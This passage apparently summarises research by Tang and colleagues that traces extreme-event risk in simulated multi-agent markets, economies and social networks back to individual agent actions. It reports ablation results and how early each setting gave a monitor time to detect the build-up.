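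If the agents had to decide again, each combination would need its own continuations. With 1,000 sequences, thirty steps and 149 continuations per combination, that would be about 4.5 million continuations.

Tang and colleagues checked the shares by removing the ten actions with the highest shares and running the simulation again. In the financial market, this lowered the final risk by 51% to 78%, depending on the model. Removing actions that a language model picked out from the transcript changed the final risk by less than 10% in either direction. The results were less consistent in the economy, where removing the top ten actions lowered the risk by 1% to 57%.

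They also added up the shares over time to see how early the danger had formed. In the economy, the actions that accounted for 90% of the threshold for an extreme event were complete with 46% to 79% of the run remaining, on average. In the market, the figure was 3% to 22%, and in the social network it was below 2%. A monitor would have had much more time to detect the build-up in the economy than in the other two. These figures come from runs known to have ended in an extreme event, so they show when the danger formed but not whether anyone could have recognised it then.
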